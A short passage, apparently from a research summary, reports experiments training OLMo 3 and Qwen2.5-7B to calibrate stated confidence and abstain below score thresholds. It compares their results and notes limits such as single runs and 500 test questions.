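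He also trained OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated P(True) as a percentage. In two of three runs, the model ended up stating 29% for about 99% of its answers. Applying a 75% threshold to these percentages meant passing on every question.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the opposite result. The same training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 raised its score from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. Training it to state its confidence also raised its score, to 0.074 when it answered only if its stated confidence met a threshold.

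One possible reason is that the Qwen model had more examples of answering under a strict threshold, since 29% of its training targets at 0.9 were answers. Moon didn't test this explanation. The Qwen results also come from only one training run per method and 500 test questions.
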